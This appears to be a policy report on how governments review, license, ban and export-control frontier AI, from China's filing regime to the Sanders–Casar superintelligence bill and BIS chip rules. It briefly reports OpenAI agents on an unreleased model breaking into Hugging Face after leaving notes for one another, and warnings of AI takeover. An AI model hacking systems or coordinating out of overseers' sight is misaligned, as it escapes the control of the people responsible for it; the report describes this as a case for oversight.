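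OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber ability by OpenAI's own measure, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-5.6, which stayed below that level, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI itself slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying customers within days and kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

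OpenAI did not mention a government review in the *Safety overview* (2026) it published that day. Officials may have tested Astra under the secret framework, or the company may have adopted a staged release to avoid another request. Either way, the US government seems to have put up less visible resistance to the more dangerous model than to the weaker one.

### China's compulsory filing

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. The rule applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any chatbot open to the public. The provider carries out a security assessment and files it with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing includes the provider's test questions, its list of blocked keywords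 and its rules for labelling training data. Officials also test the model's answers themselves before the national office decides.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what a model must achieve. It lists 31 risks, among them content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. It must also refuse no more than 5% of those on another list, which includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

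The CAC counted 302 completed filings at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It lists the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked competitors for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

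After approval, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service if it does not comply. The hundreds of filings show that a state can run compulsory review on a large scale without stopping its AI industry. They are weaker evidence of whether review can catch dangerous abilities, because the Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says. A question bank can test for forbidden opinions fairly easily, but finding out whether a model can break into a hospital network takes skilled testers and a realistic target.

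### The MONITOR Act and other American proposals

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce compulsory approval in the United States. A proposed regulator would evaluate advanced models, and developers would have to wait for its decision before releasing them.

Members of Congress have proposed several other forms of review:

- In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
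- Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to the most powerful models for 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the agency would check whether a model could launch a cyberattack or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
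- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a system in which independent organisations test models against a standard that CAISI sets. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.
- Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

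In June, OpenAI published its own proposal, which would make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most powerful models. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal. The tests' usefulness would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Money and staff would matter even more under the MONITOR Act, because a regulator with too few testers would have to choose between approving models it had barely examined and delaying safe ones.

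### The argument for licensing

Licensing appeals most to people who think the damage from a bad release could be too large or too fast to repair. A fine under SB 53 comes after the harm and would cover little of it. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes that CAISI block models with unacceptably high risks and allow the release of others, and argues that the public already understands this kind of regulation.

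Schiff expects competition to break down voluntary promises, because a company that delays a release for safety reasons can lose customers to one that doesn't. A licence would impose the same delay on every company. Trump described the industry's September accord as "morally binding", but Schiff replies in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that there is "too much profit motive" for such promises to be enough.

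Some developers agree. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. By September he was warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's second condition matters because an informal veto already exists. The GPT-5.6 review had no published standard, no deadline for the limited launch and no body to which OpenAI could appeal. Trahan described the process as "No law. No process. No oversight" in Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A statute could require written reasons, a fixed time limit and review by a court. It would not guarantee fair treatment, but it would give a company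 grounds to object if officials punished it for its politics. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

### The argument against it

Opponents of licensing see the same events as a reason not to give officials a legal veto, since officials who stretched a voluntary review this far might stretch a veto further. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

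Licensing could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Start-ups often can't afford the lawyers, security-cleared staff and Washington team that a large laboratory can. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that business interests may partly explain OpenAI's support for compulsory testing, which could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Secrecy adds to the advantage because, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, only the big companies have read the rules. Stan reports that a coalition from the left and right wants them published.

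There is still little evidence of regulatory capture. Three large laboratories commented on the draft framework, but the process can also hurt a leading company, as happened with GPT-5.6. A law could reduce the risk of capture by setting public criteria and exempting models far below the frontier.

Delay is easier to measure. GPT-5.6 took 13 days to get from its first 20 customers to the public, after about a month of previews. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others. Open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months on public tests, so a 30-day wait would use up roughly a fifth of an American company's market lead. The company's research lead would not shrink, because it could keep training its next model during the wait. A 30-day wait therefore looks acceptable if the tests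 find serious problems, but one as long as the Hangzhou company's would use up much more of the market lead.

The most serious weakness of a release licence is that a model can do harm before anyone applies for one. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Nolan, citing OpenAI researchers, reports that the trouble began in early May, when agents that struggled with their tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review of the nearly finished model would have come too late. China's Interim Measures have the same gap, since they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

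The White House framework reportedly limits employees' access during the 30 days, but by then they may have used the model for months. A licence could instead apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a private version of this that OpenAI introduced for Astra. Astra models had to pass an alignment test, meant to detect whether they pursue unintended goals, and then go through a period of restricted use before more employees could use them as coding agents. OpenAI sets the pass mark itself, and no American law requires a public official to check the result.

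## Bans on AI products, uses and development

A ban forbids something even if the developer could show that it is safe, unlike a licensing rule, which lets the developer go ahead once officials approve. Governments have banned particular products, such as a chatbot, and particular uses, such as reading workers' emotions from their faces. Some legislators now want to ban the development of a whole class of AI systems.

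Each kind of ban has to be enforced differently. A ban on a product depends on cooperation from the provider, the app stores or the internet companies that carry it. A ban on a use requires the government to find out what employers, police forces and other users are doing. A ban on development requires officials to know what is happening inside laboratories and data centres before anything reaches the public.

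### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority restrict a company's use of personal data. The Garante saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train ChatGPT. It also objected that OpenAI did not tell people about the collection or check users' ages.

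OpenAI, not the Garante, blocked access to the website from Italy, because a company that ignores an order like the Garante's risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

In April the Garante set out its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, choose a valid legal basis for doing so, and let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected or deleted. It also had to start asking users their ages immediately and plan a system to verify them. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after withdrawing it. The conditions did not require OpenAI to retrain the model, so the ban changed the company's privacy practices but left the product largely unchanged.

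The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They then compared the change in Italian output after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

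Many Italians apparently found a way back to ChatGPT within a few days, which may explain the recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted average of other countries whose earlier figures had closely followed Italy's. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, both pointed to a significant rise in the use of tools that get around blocking.

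The 50% figure should be treated with caution, because a larger version of the study had more mixed results. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly wrote more and better code than before. Experienced programmers became less productive, but only at routine tasks.

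### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free app and R1, a model that came close to the best American ones of the time. The app sent users' data to servers in China, and within weeks several governments had restricted it. Most of the restrictions covered only the governments' own staff and equipment.

| Government | When (2025) | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data |
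| South Korea | February to April | New downloads of the app |
| Taiwan | From January | Use by government agencies, public schools and state-owned companies |
| Australia | February | Use on federal government devices |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | January and February | Use on state government devices |
| Czech Republic | July | Use in the state administration |

Italy went furthest. The Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then issued the same kind of order it had used against OpenAI, though the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Such an order works only if someone obeys it, and DeepSeek had much less to lose in Europe than OpenAI did.

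South Korea negotiated with DeepSeek, which agreed to suspend new downloads of its app while the privacy regulator examined it. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available. The app returned to the stores after about two months with a revised privacy policy. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide what to do.

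A ban on official devices is easier to enforce because the government owns the devices and can discipline its employees. Its purpose is also narrower, since it is meant to keep official documents off Chinese servers, not to change what the public uses.

It is hard to tell how much these measures reduced the use of DeepSeek. Download figures exclude people who use the website or run the model without DeepSeek's involvement. R1 is an open-weight model, so banning the app does little to restrict the model itself. Microsoft offered R1 to cloud customers within days of its release, but its president, Brad Smith, later told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. The two policies are consistent because a copy on Microsoft's servers sends nothing to China.

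States can ban hardware in a similar way, as China did when it barred its companies from buying certain Nvidia chips.

### Uses that the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight uses of AI, whoever made the system. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in ways unrelated or out of proportion to what they did. Another is predicting whether someone will commit a crime based only on their profile or personality. The article also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

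These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the fines for breaking them since August 2025. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the limit for providers of general-purpose models.

Article 5 of the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A call centre therefore breaks the law if it monitors its employees with software that detects anger in a person's voice. The ban doesn't cover using the same software on customers, according to guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025. The distinction exists because employees can't easily refuse monitoring by their employer. Using the software on customers still counts as high-risk, but the AI Omnibus postponed the duties that apply to such use.

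An inspector would learn little from the software, because the offence depends on whose voice the company analyses. Enforcement therefore relies on national authorities and complaints from employees.

Regulators imposed the best-known penalties for a practice on the list under privacy law, before Article 5 applied. Clearview AI, an American company, built a database of billions of faces from the internet and sold searches to police forces. Italy fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority said that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. Article 5 allows larger fines, but they will be just as hard to enforce against companies with no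 staff or assets in Europe.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the creation of a superintelligent AI system, whatever its intended use. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United Kingdom have a bill with the same aim.

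The first of the bill's three layers is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most domains, or AI that can destroy humanity or strip it of power, even if it is less capable in other ways.

The second layer would ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons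 of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits.

The last layer is a temporary pause on advanced AI. It would begin when the bill became law, with no accident or test result needed to trigger it. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before deploying it.

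The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. Individuals, including company decision-makers, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

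Unlike a licence for public release, the ban would also cover systems a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. It was still in committee in early November, and the Republicans who control Congress have struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he did not know the word's specific meaning in the field, because in the same speech he adopted "super intelligence" as the official name for all AI.

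Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. He thinks it might attract some Republicans in the new Congress. A proposal in California would also limit AI that improves itself.

### Moratoria on data centres

Governments can also slow AI development by blocking new data centres, which they have done for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Singapore allowed no new data centres from 2019 until early 2022 because of their demand for electricity and land. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality declared a one-year pause in 2019, and in February 2022 the Dutch government stopped permits for the largest centres for nine months.

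Local governments in the United States began to follow as the AI boom brought more projects. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres in August 2025 after residents objected to a secretive project near their drinking-water wells. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

Sanders introduced a national version on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the sponsor in the House. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also stop companies from upgrading existing AI data centres and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee.

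Officials can easily enforce a ban on building data centres, but it is a slow and imprecise safety measure. Developers could keep training models on the chips they already have, and the ban would apply equally to a data centre that serves a hospital's records and one that trains a frontier model. A local moratorium may only move the project to the next county.

### The case for a ban on development

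Supporters of a development ban point out that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and that the companies' own leaders say they may not be able to control such systems. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more powerful while they admit to losing control of them. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Supporters conclude that waiting for proof of danger makes no sense, because the proof could be an irreversible disaster.

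Some people in the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

Supporters also argue, as Schiff does for licensing, that only a law can hold every company back at once. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, collects industry leaders' statements on slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same.

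*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development. People who want a pause do not necessarily support the permanent ban and long prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Definition, detection and rivals abroad

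*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, is weakest in its definitions. As first summarised, it would have covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can equal human reasoning. Astra could therefore have been illegal at launch under the bill's first wording. The later definition narrows the permanent ban to systems that exceed humans across most domains.

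The precursor traits remain very broad. Reason points out that the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who recklessly misjudged whether a model "greatly" accelerated research could go to prison.

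Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is enthusiastic about its use in medicine. The sponsors also intend the bill to cover some abilities that AI already has, since their press release promises to halt them immediately. That answers the charge of careless drafting, but it means the bill would ban much of today's frontier AI as well as a future superintelligence. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

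Detection is difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A law that forbids an ability therefore tends to apply too late unless officials also restrict training in advance. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to do this by requiring plans before development. Officials would still have to check inside the data centre that a company was following its plan.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The cap, which inspectors could measure, would be 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is set low to allow for improvements in algorithms, but would also forbid many models that pose no great danger. Governments would also have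 to prohibit some research, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

The third objection is that other countries would carry on. Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, raises a similar concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but declined to endorse the ban.

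Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, backed by export controls. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the domestic ban would take effect even without a treaty. Chinese open models are less than a year behind, so the United States could lose its lead during a pause of that length if Chinese companies kept up their pace. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control may accept that loss, since on that view it matters little which country builds it first. For everyone else, the case for the ban depends heavily on whether China would agree to one too.

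## How export controls on AI chips work

Sanders and Casar want export controls to back up a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The United States already uses them for a narrower purpose, to keep the best AI chips away from China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and can put them into force without first publishing a draft for comment. It has revised the chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because companies had found a lawful way around the previous version.

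### The control list and the licence

An exporter first looks up its product on the US Commerce Control List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security gives each controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the customer and what the customer will do with the product. Nvidia can normally send its H100 chip to a German company without a licence, but not to a Chinese one.

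American goods stay under these regulations after they leave the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. So a company in Singapore may need an American licence to resell a chip to a buyer in Vietnam, or to pass it to another user in Singapore. Published software and technology are exempt, including model weights that anyone can download.

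BIS announces in advance how it will treat each type of licence application. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless officials find a problem. Under a presumption of denial, it can expect a refusal unless it makes an exceptional case. In a case-by-case review, officials start without a default answer. BIS can open or close a market by changing the presumption, without changing the list of controlled chips.

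The strictest controls apply to Macau and to 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They also apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, wherever they operate.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names companies and organisations that need a licence for American goods, often including ordinary goods that others in their country can buy without one. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They need reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to. They can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

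A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. BIS suspended the rule two months later. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell*.

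Officials have to name subsidiaries one by one. In November 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China, and also listed the company's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip can travel from the factory to China without entering the United States. BIS claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if the item, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the item need not contain any American parts. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American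 tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips.

The rule has several versions, each covering particular products and customers. Some apply only to companies with a numbered footnote beside their name on the Entity List. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries with one of these footnotes. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to send these designers finished chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. A foundry in Taiwan has a strong reason to comply because it depends on American equipment and software.

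### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing it directly. Officials can do this orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. Under many of these powers, the company must stop shipments already on their way, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips, weeks before BIS published its first general rule on AI chips. BIS can issue a letter much faster than a rule, but a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling a similar chip until BIS writes to it too or changes the public rules. The public may not learn of a letter unless the company discloses it.

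### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts this as two operations, and chipmakers' advertised speeds usually do the same, so TPP is usually the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

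BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Under the thresholds set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the upper control category, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these tests:

- Its TPP is at least 4,800.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

Without the density test, a designer could avoid the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but four of them together would do the same work as the original chip. Each quarter would have the same density as the full chip, about 19, so the density test would still cover it.

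A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay just outside these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
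| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 GB/s |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s |

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can exchange data with its memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but higher memory bandwidth. Running a trained model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on calculation speed, so TPP understates how useful the H20 is for that job.

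### Repairing the rules, 2022 to 2024

The first general rule, in October 2022, covered chips that both reached the performance threshold of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China.

The same rule was meant to stop China from making advanced chips itself. It barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories, even with goods that American controls didn't otherwise cover, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. Companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

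That 2023 document dropped the connection-speed test, which had let the A800 and H800 through, and added the density test. BIS also extended the controls to the overseas subsidiaries of companies from China and other embargoed countries. To make it harder to route chips through third countries, it widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Applications for most countries outside the embargoed group had a presumption of approval, so the requirement there was mainly meant to show officials who was buying.

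In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to the parts and machines that China needed to build its own AI chips. It added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI processors, to the control list. It also added 140 entities to the Entity List and wrote two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines. These rules could apply to a foreign machine if it contained even one American chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine did. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the measures aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its domestic chip industry.

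### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies could still get American chips through countries to which they could be exported without a licence. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities. Licence applications for China and other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), equal to about 50,000 H100s.

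The rule exempted small orders, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time.

Governments outside the favoured group complained that the rule would shut them out of technology they needed. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but BIS took another 18 months to replace it. During that time, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed one under the October 2023 rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026.

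### The H20, the H200 and the 25% payment

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers might use the chips in supercomputers. The H20 still complied with BIS's public thresholds, which had not changed. In July Nvidia said the government had promised it licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Beijing then reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

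In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, and that the US government would receive 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in January 2026 by reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) limits this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to include AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919.

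The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The sales must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- The total computing power of that chip model sent to China and Macau must be no more than half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

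The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for export licences, so the administration collects the 25% payment through an import tariff rather than through the BIS rule. Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 on a narrow group of chips that included the H200, with exemptions for chips that stay in the country for uses such as data centres. BIS offers the case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and direct shipments from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in TSMC's Taiwanese factories therefore has to enter the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory does its tests, before it can go to China.

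Democrats in Congress called the permission a huge mistake that would help China's military. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that the world's AI should run on American technology. The payment complicates the security argument because the government now earns money from sales it restricts on security grounds. By the end of May 2026, the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

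### The remote access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule to restrict this. It took effect three days later, although BIS accepts comments on interim final rules and may revise them. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

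Suppose a supplier wants to ship servers to a data centre in Japan. Japan is not on the list of countries that always require a licence, so the supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

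An H100 has a performance rating of 15,832, so 757 of them fall just below the threshold of 12,000,000 and 758 exceed it. The same is true of the H200. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives figures for Nvidia's newer chips, of which 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold.

A total of 758 H100s is less than half the number that the AI Diffusion Rule let a single customer receive each year without a licence, and far too few to train a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work across several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

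The supplier must obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also extend beyond direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains AI models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one.

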